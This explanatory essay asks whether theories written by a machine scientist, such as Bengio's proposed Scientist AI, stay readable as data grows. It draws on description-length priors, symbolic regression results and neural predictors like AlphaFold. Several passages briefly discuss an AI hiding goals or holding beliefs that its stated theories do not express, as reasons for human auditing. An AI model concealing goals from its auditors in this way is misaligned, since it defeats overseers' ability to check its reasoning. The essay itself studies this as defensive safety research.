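# Whether machine-generated scientific theories stay comprehensible as they grow in complexity

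## What it means for a theory to be comprehensible

A scientific theory is an explicit set of statements, equations or program code from which someone can derive predictions about the world. It is comprehensible when a trained person can understand why it holds, predict what it implies in cases nobody has worked out yet, and adapt it to a new problem. For most of the history of science, theories were comprehensible to at least a few people because people wrote them. That reason does not apply when a program writes the theory. A program can search through far more candidate theories than any research group could, and the search itself does not guarantee that a person could understand the one it selects.

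Comprehensibility is important to some proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. These proposals would have a machine write explicit theories of the world so that people can read them and judge whether to rely on them. If the theories are ten million lines long, the plan fails, or at least becomes a different plan.

### The Scientist AI proposal

One such proposal is the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own and does not act in it. One part, the world model, generates theories to explain observations, in the form of logical statements about what causes what. The other part, the inference machine, uses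 those theories to calculate the probability that a candidate answer to a question is right. A user might ask, for example, whether a drug will work against a lung disease. The system could also act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would hurt people, so that risky actions can be blocked.

Details of the design have since changed. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the part that returns probabilities the Predictor. An Explainer proposes statements relevant to the question, and the Scaffold, a layer of ordinary code, decides whether to release the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns a probability of 0.05. LawZero compares the Predictor to a network of theories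 that people can query, and expects it to learn anything from simple principles like Newton's *f = ma* to more complicated theories of chemical compounds or social groups.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) called it a "core safety requirement" that humans understand why the system produces its statements. An answer that is wrong, or that serves a hidden goal, can look exactly like a good one, but a person can inspect the theory behind it. The plan is that a user could ask for the justification of any part of an explanation, then for the justification of that, much as scientists do when they review each other's work. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *The Scientist AI* that having to lay out its causal reasoning makes it harder for a system to hide any goals it might have.

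The formal part of the safety case depends much less on human readers. Its central theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It relies on a training process that never rewards the consequences of answers, a neutral choice of data and starting assumptions, and an argument that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with, none of which involves a human reader. But LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the system explained its data by positing a scheming agent, that explanation should show up in the statements the Explainer samples, where an auditor could find it. This check requires an auditor, human or machine, that can understand the statements. If the theories were unreadable, the theorem would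 still hold, but there would be one fewer way to check its assumptions. Unreadable theories would also be hard to reconcile with LawZero's *Research* page, which describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable".

### Three things that can grow

"Too complex to understand" can mean several things, and Newton's theory of gravity is a convenient case for pulling them apart. The law is one line:

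F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Any two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², which grows with the product of their masses, m₁ and m₂, and shrinks with the square of the distance r between them. G is a constant.

That line is the **statement** of the theory. To predict anything about a real system, we also need particulars, which here are each body's mass, three coordinates and three components of velocity. The Sun and eight planets require only 63 such numbers. A theory of a liver cell or a national economy might consist almost entirely of particulars, and its statement could then become too long to read.

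The **derivations** are the chains of steps from the theory to particular conclusions, and they can be long even when the statement is short. For two bodies, a few pages of mathematics give the shape of the orbit. For three or more there is no comparable general formula, so astronomers calculate in small steps, working out every pull and then moving every body slightly each time. With n bodies there are n(n − 1)/2 pulls to work out at each step, which is 36 for the Sun and planets and 499,500 for a cluster of a thousand stars, though the law stays the same. Bengio and colleagues base an argument on this difference between a short theory and the long work of applying it. Their example is the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, while perfect play is beyond any computer and strong play takes a large neural network. They think that, in general, a description of how the world works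 is far smaller than what is needed to answer questions about it.

Comprehensibility also depends on the **number of rival theories** that someone holds at once. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newtonian calculations allowed. One could keep Newton's law of gravitation and add an unseen planet close to the Sun, or change the law's exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, as Asaph Hall suggested in 1894. Einstein's general relativity provided the correct explanation in 1915. A careful reasoner in 1900 would have kept more than one possibility open, and the Scientist AI should routinely do the same. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages across both. That is easy enough to follow with two theories, but it is much less obvious that anyone could say what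 the averaged answer rests on with ten thousand, even if each were a page long and perfectly clear.

A theory can be hard to comprehend because its calculations are long or because its statement is long. Someone who cannot follow a thousand-body calculation can still read the inverse-square law and dispute it. But if a theory takes ten million lines to state, a reader may follow any one derivation that uses twenty of them and still not know what the other lines would add.

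### Prior, posterior and description length

To average over rival theories, a machine needs a weight for each of them. The Scientist AI takes its weights from Bayesian probability, a standard method for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. Each theory begins with a **prior**, the probability it has before the data come in. The data then count for or against it according to how probable the theory made them, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all the theories add up to one, gives the **posterior**, the theory's probability after the data:

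posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

Bengio and colleagues base a theory's prior probability on its **description length**, the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write the theory down in some fixed language. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a theory ten bits longer than another has a prior 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times smaller. The two become equally probable only if the longer theory makes the observed data 1,024 times more probable than the shorter one does.

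Hall's exponent, for example, has eight more decimal digits than Newton's. At roughly 3.3 bits a digit, these add about 27 bits to the law's description, so the amended law starts out around a hundred million times less probable than Newton's. It could make up the difference only by fitting the observations much better.

Description length depends on the language. Newton's law takes one line for a reader who already has the concepts of mass, force and distance, but much more if the language has to define them first. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question, but they expect the theories to be readable, partly because of the built-in preference for short theories.

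### Checkable, surveyable, comprehensible

A theory or derivation is **checkable** when a person or program can test its correctness step by step, with or without understanding it. It is **surveyable** when a person or a community of experts can go through all of it and check it. Comprehensibility requires more than either, so a theory can be surveyable without being comprehensible, just as it can be checkable without being surveyable.

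The number 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 has more than 41 million digits and is prime. The classic test for numbers of this form starts with 4, squares it, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after division by the candidate. It then repeats these steps on the remainder, 136,279,839 times in all, and the candidate is prime exactly when the last remainder is zero. Every step is school arithmetic, and a computer can check the calculation by rerunning it, but the calculation is not surveyable because no team of people could work through it all.

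A calculation can be surveyable, in that a person can check every step, without being comprehensible. Consider a procedure that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 from 27 and 18 from 28. A person can check the 111 steps by hand in half an hour without learning why 27 takes so much longer than its neighbours.

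The first n odd numbers add up to n². If dots are arranged in a square, each new odd number is the number of dots in the L-shaped border that makes the square one size larger. A person who has seen this knows why the rule holds. They also know, without adding anything, that the first hundred odd numbers come to 10,000. And they can adapt the rule to even numbers. Each even number is one more than the odd number before it, so the first n even numbers add up to n² + n.

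Surveyability is a matter of degree. A specialist can follow an argument that a student can't, and fifty specialists can divide up an argument that none of them could follow alone. A comprehensible theory can also be false. The hypothesis that an unseen planet orbits near the Sun was easy to understand, but there is no such planet.

In mathematics, software has taken over much of the checking. A proof is a derivation from axioms. A **proof assistant**, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software in which people or AI systems write proofs precisely enough for a program to check each step. That program, the **kernel**, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, and it is kept small so that experts can scrutinise it closely. Someone who trusts the kernel and has read the theorem and its definitions carefully can accept the result without reading the proof, even if the proof runs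 to a million lines and the rest of the proof assistant has bugs.

The kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the formal statement captures what people meant by it, and it does not explain why the theorem is true. Theories about the world must also be tested against observation. A kernel could confirm that elliptical orbits follow from the inverse-square law, but only observation can show whether planets obey that law. Even so, mathematics is where people have the most experience with correct derivations too long to read, from the four colour theorem in 1976 to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

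### When the written theory drives the predictions

Reading a machine's theory is useful as a safety measure only if that theory produces the machine's predictions. Fornasiere and colleagues make this a design aim, writing that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure". The published designs partly meet this aim. In the 2025 version, the inference machine is a neural network trained largely on examples that the world model generates, and Bengio and colleagues accept that its quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows the mechanics of flowing water but also has a fast, wordless sense of where the water will go. In the 2026 version, the Predictor can answer directly from its network, or average over statements that the Explainer samples and return them with its answer. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might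 still contain beliefs that no statement expresses.

Determining whether a network's stated reasons are its real ones is a hard problem, and a separate one from size. Suppose someone has solved it, so that the written theory is the one that generates the network's answers. The remaining question is whether anyone can understand it.

If the theories are short and legible, people can look for errors in them, argue about them and use them without the machine, as with any scientific theory. If they are too vast to survey, people can still check the derivations with a program, test predictions against new data, inspect samples and ask questions about particular parts. They would then be trusting the whole theory because of those tests, without having seen for themselves why it holds. Theories may well be short in some subjects and vast in others, with perhaps a page for the planets and ten million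 lines for the liver cell.

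## Why a machine scientist prefers short theories, and why they grow with the data

Bengio and colleagues devote only two paragraphs of their 2025 paper to arguing that the Scientist AI's theories will be readable. They start from the Bayesian weighting, which favours theories that are compact and predict the data well. In practice the likelihood also favours theories that need little computation, because a machine with limited computing power cannot accurately work out the predictions of a theory that needs a lot. They expect these preferences to lead to explanations like those of human science, which are often concise causal mechanisms stated in words or mathematics. The machine would build a sparse causal model, in which each quantity has only a few direct causes, and would introduce abstractions to separate the causes from one another.

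This plausibly explains which of two theories the machine would choose, but we can infer much less from it about how long the chosen theory would be. Even with a strong preference for short theories, the machine could choose one of ten million lines if every shorter theory fit the data badly enough.

A sparse model with 10,000 variables and three direct causes for each has 30,000 causal links, out of nearly 50 million possible. Anyone can read the entry for one variable in ten seconds, but reading all the entries would take about 28 hours, and the reader still wouldn't know what happens when a change spreads through thousands of variables. Bengio and colleagues expect roughly this shape, "a large number of simpler and specialized causal mechanisms". It would be a big improvement on the single opaque neural network they compare it with. They also allow that some mechanisms may need a complicated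 numerical formula. As a last resort, the machine could include the parameters of a trained predictor in its theory, though the prior would count heavily against this.

The preference for theories that need little computation partly works against compactness. The equations of quantum physics are short, but no one can use them directly to predict how a large biological system will behave. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the machine would therefore use chemistry for larger molecules and biology for still larger systems, though these theories are approximate and narrower in scope. People already know how to read them. But the machine would need them in addition to Schrödinger's equation, and a chemistry textbook is far longer than that equation.

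### A one-off cost and a repeated saving

The effect of predictive accuracy on length is easier to see with a **two-part code**. Suppose we want to send a colleague a large table of observations in as few bits as possible. We first send a theory H, then whatever our colleague needs in order to reconstruct the data D with the theory's help. The total length is

L(H) + L(D given H)

In 1978, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen made this sum the basis of minimum description length, a method of choosing theories. If a theory assigns probability p to an observation, the best code needs −log₂ p bits to record it. That is almost no bits when p is close to 1, and the number rises as p falls.

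The two-part code is the Bayesian posterior in another form. With a prior of 2^(−L(H)), taking the logarithm gives

−log₂(prior × likelihood) = L(H) + L(D given H)

so the theory with the highest posterior probability is also the one with the shortest total message.

The theory's length enters the sum once, but the second term grows with every observation. Suppose an addition to the theory costs k bits and saves s bits per observation on average. It shortens the message once the number of observations n is greater than k/s, so even a very small saving is enough given sufficient data. The prior penalises length but sets no maximum. Bengio and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the machine could express whatever theory turns out to be right.

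Consider a subject with many effects of decreasing size, each of which takes 30 bits to state. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so 30 bits corresponds to a phrase about as long as "smoking raises lung cancer risk". Adding one such effect makes the theory's prior about a billion times smaller. Suppose the largest effect saves 0.1 bits per observation, and the i-th largest saves 0.1/i². The i-th effect then belongs in the best theory when

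0.1n/i² > 30, or n > 300·i²

The theory therefore has about √(n/300) effects. The table compares this with a subject where each effect saves half as much as the one before it.

| Observations | Effects in the best theory if the i-th saves 0.1/i² bits | Effects if each saves half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | about 10 | 7 |
| 3 million | about 100 | 14 |
| 300 million | about 1,000 | 20 |

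In the middle column, a hundred times more data makes the theory ten times longer. At one line per effect, it grows from a short list to about twenty pages. In the right-hand column it hardly grows, and if the world contained only 15 effects, it would stop at 15. Both columns use the same prior and differ in how quickly the effects become negligible.

For simplicity, the calculation ignores the extra bits needed to state each effect as the data grow. Most effects include a number, such as the size of a risk, and more data justify stating it more precisely. Rissanen found that with n observations, each number takes about ½ log₂ n bits. Going from 30,000 to 300 million observations adds six or seven bits to each effect, which slows the growth slightly.

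Most of the long theory adds little to average accuracy. In the 1/i² case, the first ten effects provide 94% of the total possible savings, and the first hundred provide 99.4%. Someone who read only the first ten lines would know most of what helps with a typical prediction.

For safety, though, the average can be misleading. The hundredth effect saves only 0.00001 bits per observation, but it might be a faint influence on everyone or save one whole bit in one case out of 100,000, such as a fatal drug reaction in people with a rare gene. An auditor would want to read the line describing such a reaction, but its position in the list wouldn't distinguish it from a faint influence.

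### How the language changes the length

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently worked out how much the choice of language can change a description's length. Their **invariance theorem** applies to any two languages A and B that can express every possible computation. For every object x,

L_A(x) ≤ L_B(x) + c

where L_A(x) and L_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in the two languages. The constant c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A, and it does not depend on x. The proof is short. To describe x in A, one can always write down the interpreter and follow it with the description in B.

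The constant c hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can dominate comparisons between short ones. If c is 10,000 bits, the prior probability of a theory that takes a few hundred bits to write in one language can differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in another. The data would eventually outweigh this difference, but that could take a long time.

The Scientist AI uses mostly natural language, along with mathematics and code. Bengio gave one reason in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Some approaches to safe AI need a mathematical formula for harm, and he thinks it is essentially impossible to write one for matters involving people and society. Natural language lets the system consider several readings of "harm" and become less certain when they give different answers.

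This choice also lets a theory use human concepts without becoming much longer, since words like "fever" and "inflation" need no definition. Similarly, in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), the physicist Miles Cranmer says that restricting a program to symbolic mathematics, as his equation-finding software PySR does, biases it toward the ideas that people have already built physics from. He finds that the equations are readable and often work better on unfamiliar data, though the search takes a great deal of computation. *A General Theory of Scientific Discovery for AI* (2026) measures how many bits a theory needs given the concepts that its field already has. On that measure, a theory close to the textbooks is short even if a newcomer would need years to learn it.

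However, the invariance theorem shows why the advantage of human language is limited. Suppose English needs 60 bits for each effect that a purpose-built notation could state in 30, and defining the notation in English takes 10,000 bits. A theory with more than 333 effects is then shorter if it defines the notation first and uses it throughout. Scientists also coin terms, and people learned "gene" and "entropy" because they were useful. But a machine could introduce thousands of terms, each defined using earlier ones, and the result could be grammatical English that nobody can follow.

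Familiar words might also acquire unfamiliar meanings. Bengio (2025) named this possibility in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on separating prediction from goals, when an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He has arguments that the meanings shouldn't drift, but he could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the system's use of words with an ordinary language model's. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that a hidden meaning would lengthen the theory, because the ordinary meaning already helps to explain paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions across many sources. This is a reasonable argument against arbitrary drift, but it is weaker against a new meaning that predicts slightly better than the old one, because the added length again counts only once, while the improvement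 applies to every observation.

### Short laws and many small causes

Whether the theories stay short therefore depends mostly on the world. Physics gives the most reason for optimism. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had a patchwork of laws for electricity and magnetism. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, James Clerk Maxwell replaced them with four short equations, which also had implications far beyond the phenomena he started from. Bengio and colleagues think that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify laws like these, because stating them takes so few bits.

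Maxwell's equations also show that a theory can get shorter as knowledge grows. In the worked example, a hundred separate effects take 3,000 bits. If someone discovered a mechanism that took 500 bits to state and implied all hundred, the best theory would be five-sixths shorter and just as accurate. The growth in the table therefore depends on the effects being independent of each other. If they have a common cause, a long list may mean that nobody has found the right theory yet.

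A machine that prefers the shorter theory may still fail to find it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where each position is a theory and its altitude is the theory's probability. The explorer can guess from the terrain where other mountains might be, but cannot be sure of having found them all. They propose giving the system every existing human theory as a candidate. This would stop it from overlooking Maxwell's equations, but it wouldn't help where no person has found a compact theory. As of 2025, their proposed methods for sampling theories had produced only theories that were about particular domains and short enough for a fairly small neural network to write.

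Many biological phenomena have no known theory as compact as Maxwell's equations. Human height, for example, depends on a very large number of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. By 2014, the GIANT consortium, an international group of geneticists, had identified 697 variants associated with height, using data from about 250,000 people. By 2022 it had identified 12,111 using data from 5.4 million people, and these accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. The sample grew about 21-fold and the list of variants about 17-fold. Under the square-root rule in the worked example, the list would have grown less than fivefold.

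Geneticists' usual test for statistical significance works much like selection by minimum description length. In effect, it requires each variant to improve the fit by about 21 bits, however large the sample. With that threshold fixed, more data have produced a much longer list of variants, as we would expect from the two-part code. Many questions about society probably have the same structure. Whether one person votes or loses a job may depend on hundreds of circumstances, few of which have much effect on anyone else.

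Some of the most successful scientific AI systems do not aim for short laws. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, "natural law models." It explains that they don't necessarily contain final theories in closed form, but often yield intermediate representations or accurate rules of thumb that help with further discovery. Researchers got very useful predictions without finding a compact theory of protein folding beyond the known physics, though one may still exist.

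### Computational irreducibility and levels of abstraction

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, gave a different reason to doubt that simple accounts are always available. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he studied cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule. In his Rule 30, a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose centre column looks random. Wolfram argued that many systems are **computationally irreducible**, meaning that no method predicts their state after a million steps much faster than running the million steps.

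An irreducible system can have a short theory. Rule 30 takes only eight bits to specify, and the difficulty lies in deriving its consequences. That difficulty is closer to what computer scientists call logical depth, the computing time needed to unfold something from its shortest descriptions. But a machine with limited computing power may be unable to run a short law far enough to answer a question. It then has to add approximate rules, special cases and measured values, as the machine in Bengio and colleagues' example adds chemistry to quantum physics. A world with very short fundamental laws could therefore still require a very long theory for practical use.

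The usual reply is that useful theories leave out detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a one-line equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature without tracking any of them. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this idea on Wolfram's own systems in work published in 2004 and 2006. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the information in each block, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly predicted what remained. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including Rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible in Wolfram's sense. They found no such rule for the other 16, which include Rule 30.

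I think their result answers the strongest form of Wolfram's worry, since an irreducible system can have a simple and accurate large-scale description. But that description may not answer the questions people care about. For example, children of unusually tall parents tend to be tall too, though on average closer to the population mean than their parents. This well-known rule is useful without mentioning any of the 12,111 variants, but it doesn't identify the genes that a researcher would need to know about to find a drug for a growth disorder.

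The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues keeps the prior that favours short descriptions but still allows theories of any length. Their causal model covers too many variables for an explicit list of equations, so they treat it as a program that takes a variable's name and returns its equation. A user would normally read only the few statements that the Explainer samples for a particular question. They assume that statements of fact will be central to the best explanations, because a fact such as "compound C has property P" can account for many separate reports. They present this as a premise to test in experiments, partly by inspecting the Explainer's samples. Those samples could also show how many statements a hard question needs, which the preference for short descriptions does not determine.

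## How long machine-found theories of the natural world have been

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that search data for formulas. Many of these programs report the most accurate formula they found at each length, which gives direct evidence of how long a machine's theory needs to be. In mechanics, a one-line formula is often enough. For clouds, an equation with about ten constants achieves most of the accuracy of a neural network with thousands. No one has found a short formula that predicts protein shapes or next week's weather as well as the best networks do.

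### How a program searches for formulas

**Symbolic regression** searches for a formula that fits a table of data, varying both the formula's form and its constants. Ordinary regression fixes the form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. Miles Cranmer's PySR, a widely used program for symbolic regression, stores each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations such as addition where branches join. By default, PySR measures a formula's length by counting the nodes in its tree. Newton's Gm₁m₂/r² has nine nodes, five for the symbols (G, m₁, m₂, and r twice) and four for the operations.

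As Cranmer explains in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), the search is a kind of artificial evolution. It starts with 40 populations of 1,000 random formulas, each about as simple as x + 3.2, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a few formulas at random from one population and measure how far their predictions are from the data. Penalise lengths that have recently been common, so that the search keeps exploring both short and long formulas.
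2. Copy one formula, usually the best of the group, and change it, for example by turning a plus sign into a multiplication sign or by swapping a branch with another formula.
3. Put the new formula into the population in place of the oldest one.
4. From time to time, simplify the algebra and fine-tune the constants.

As it searches, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each length. Plotting the error of these formulas against their length gives a curve called the **Pareto front**. Switching from one formula on the curve to another always sacrifices some accuracy or some simplicity.

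The user still has to choose a point on the curve. *Automated discovery of interpretable gravitational-wave population models* (2022) uses a common rule, which favours the formula whose extra nodes reduce the logarithm of the error most per node. Halving the error with two extra nodes therefore scores better than halving it with ten. Unlike the Bayesian weighting in the Scientist AI, this rule doesn't depend on the number of observations, so it doesn't favour longer formulas as data accumulate.

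### An accuracy-length curve for clouds

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are often 80 km wide, too coarse to show individual clouds, so they need a rule to estimate how much of each box is cloudy. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) and *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024) compare rules of very different lengths, using a detailed simulation with a 2.5 km grid as the truth.

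| Rule | Adjustable constants | Root-mean-square error, in percentage points of cloud cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sundqvist scheme, the existing rule | 8 | up to 25 |
| One equation found by PySR | 11 | 10.2 |
| Separate PySR equations for four kinds of cloud | 33 | 10.6 |
| Neural network | 9,345 | 8.5 |

PySR's equation has only three more constants than the existing rule and less than half that rule's worst error. The network has 9,000 more constants than the equation, but its error is less than two points lower. Better inputs helped more than extra constants did, and a network given 24 measurements of the surrounding air, instead of the equation's five, reduced the error to 5.5 points. That network accounts for about 98% of the variation in cloud cover, compared with about 94% for the equation.

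The equation adds three terms, which depend on humidity and temperature, on how quickly humidity changes with height, and on the amount of cloud water and ice. The second term matters most for the low cloud decks off coasts such as Peru's and Namibia's, which older rules tend to miss. Reading the equation also exposed a mistake: in about 1% of samples, it predicted more cloud as the air became drier. The researchers corrected this with one substitution. The 24-input network makes a similar mistake in very humid air, and correcting it would be much harder.

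People chose this equation partly because they could read it, but a Bayesian machine might well have chosen the network. If each constant takes 32 bits and the errors follow a bell curve, the 9,345-constant network takes about 300,000 more bits to write down than the equation, but it describes each observation in about 0.26 fewer bits. It therefore becomes the better theory after about 1.1 million independent observations. The data set has about 290 million samples. Neighbouring samples are alike and count for less, but the network would still be the better theory even if only one sample in 200 were independent.

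The same pattern appeared when the researchers retuned their rules on a different dataset, ERA5, which reconstructs past weather from observations. After training on a single column of air, PySR's equation had an error of about 12 points, compared with 14 for the best networks. With a year of data, the networks were more accurate.

The equation has also worked in practice. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put it into the global climate model ICON. The error in cloud cover was 15% lower worldwide and 76% lower over the Southern Ocean than in an equally tuned version using the old rule. The model also responded plausibly when they warmed the sea surface by 4°C. But they had to retune 24 constants across the model's treatment of clouds and convection, and the equation remains one readable part of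 a very large program.

### Laws that programs have recovered

In the late 1970s a program called BACON rediscovered simple physical laws from idealised data. Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson presented in 2009, found conservation laws in recordings of swinging pendulums. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested their program AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It recovered all of them, and Eureqa recovered 71. One of the longer equations, the law of gravitation written in three coordinates, has nine variables and about 20 nodes.

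Even when the form is right, the constants may need a person's judgement. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) gives this formula, here rounded, which AI Feynman found for the distance r of Mars from the Sun:

r = (0.0274 sin λ + 0.0555 cos λ + 0.6639)^(−1.0007)

where λ is the planet's angular position. With an exponent of exactly −1, this is Kepler's ellipse. A physicist would round the exponent, for much the same reason that a preference for short theories counts against Asaph Hall's 2.00000016.

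Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from NASA's data on 31 bodies in the solar system. They trained a neural network on 30 years of positions and velocities, then ran PySR on the part of the network that computes the force between two bodies. Newton's formula scored best among more than 100 million candidates, and it predicted later orbits more accurately than the network it came from. One component of the force, GM₁M₂x/r³, has 13 nodes, and a longer formula with 17 nodes predicted the same orbits. In this case, error stops falling with length once the formula reaches Newton's law, whereas on the cloud curve it was still falling at 9,345 constants.

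*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that develops a whole theory of mechanics rather than a formula for one relationship. The program started with 46 simulated experiments involving balls, springs, slopes and planets, and no concepts such as mass or energy. It defined a ball's mass, for example, by how far the ball stretches a given spring. After up to 1,200 trials, it had on average about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

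At 140 entries, the theory is longer than a textbook's statement of the same physics, partly because the program's language has no vectors and so treats the second law separately in each direction. But a physicist could read it in an afternoon, and its general laws make it much shorter than it would otherwise be. The second law in one direction sums three terms: mass times acceleration, a spring term and a gravity term. For a ball on a slope attached to a spring, the equation derived from that law is several times as long because it has to include the slope's orientation. A program that searched each experiment separately would have to find and store dozens of equations like that.

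Newer systems use language models to propose formulas and ordinary code to fit the constants. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, has 239 problems, some of which rewrite textbook equations in unfamiliar forms so that a model can't reproduce them from memory. The best system recovered about 32% of the rewritten equations. That system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then, so its score is a poor guide to what systems could do in late 2026. The score does suggest that some earlier successes with famous equations came from memory. If so, machine-found theories look more like textbook equations than they would in a new field.

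The Neural Theorizer, described in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026), writes programs instead of equations. Baek, Lee and colleagues trained it on pairs of observations from before and after a change. Each program describes a change as a sequence of basic operations, such as moving an object left and then down twice. In a simple grid world, they trained it on changes of one to three steps and tested it on changes of up to eight. They applied each program to a second example of the same change to check that it was more than a record of the first. In their hardest setting, the programs scored 0.93 out of 1 on unseen combinations of moves and 0.85 on longer sequences.

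The system penalizes long programs, but when Baek and colleagues increased the penalty, the score on unseen combinations fell to 0.16. The system had merged several moves into single operations, which shortened each program but made the operations much less reusable. The programs are also short only when written in the system's own operations. A neural network carries out each operation, and Baek and colleagues warn that the operations may not match any concept people have. An eight-step program is easy to read once someone has worked out what each step does, but its length doesn't include that work.

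### Accurate predictors without a short theory

Weather forecasting has both a short theory and very large predictors. The equations for moving air fit on a page, but forecasting with them takes a supercomputer and many approximate rules, including one for cloud cover. The neural networks that now compete with this approach grew from about 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) in 2019 to 256 million in 2024, according to Beucler and colleagues. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with about 37 million parameters, beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures in a 2023 comparison.

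Nobody has distilled such a network into a short set of formulas. Beucler and colleagues write that it is hard to pinpoint why these models do so well, even with tools made for explaining neural networks. They succeeded with a much smaller problem, cloud cover in one box at a time.

For protein structure, the gap between networks and compact theories is wider. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters. In a 2020 competition, its median error for the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. The most compact rival theory consists of physics formulas for the forces between atoms, with a long table of constants. In principle, these formulas can be used to simulate how any protein folds. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used them to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins on a supercomputer built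 for the purpose. Those proteins had 10 to 80 amino acids, while many have several hundred. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence in 2022 that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, a rule for which shapes are stable. If so, it may contain a more compact theory than its size suggests, but no one has written that theory down.

The evidence from genomics is mixed. In a 2009 study, Francis Galton's nineteenth-century method, a one-line rule that averages the parents' heights, accounted for about as much of the variation in height as the list of 12,111 genetic variants does. This is because the parents' heights already reflect most of the same genes.

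In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well several deep learning models, some with 100 million parameters or more, predict a cell's response when researchers alter two genes at once. None predicted it better than a short rule that adds up the effects of altering each gene alone. This probably reflects the limits of those models and their data more than the simplicity of cells, since the rule leaves out every interaction between the two genes.

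A network can have more parameters than its theory needs. GraphCast performs well with a seventh as many parameters as some of its competitors. In a study of how sunlight heats the atmosphere, Beucler and colleagues found that a network designed around the way light travels up and down performed as well as networks with ten times as many parameters. Better designs could therefore shorten some of today's networks, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave AlphaFold with almost a million parameters.

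### Good predictions and wrong laws

A network can also predict very well without having learned the short law that governs the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters, and its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used PySR to find a formula for its answers.

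They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and PySR recovered Newton's law from the predictor's outputs in all five samples.

This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without containing a short, correct theory, but much weaker evidence about machines that write their theories down and predict from them. Nobody asked the transformer for a theory, and its training didn't reward short ones. The strange formulas describe its poor answers about force, not how it predicted orbits. A machine that had to predict orbits from cos(cos(2.19m₁)) would fail immediately. Lemos and colleagues ran that kind of test when they used their formula to predict orbits.

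In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that a network's design strongly affects what it learns about orbits. They gave the network positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into 7,000 bins, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 past positions, it internally represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, as Kepler did, but with only two it represented the force, as Newton did. The network never produced an equation, so the researchers had to know what force was to look for it.

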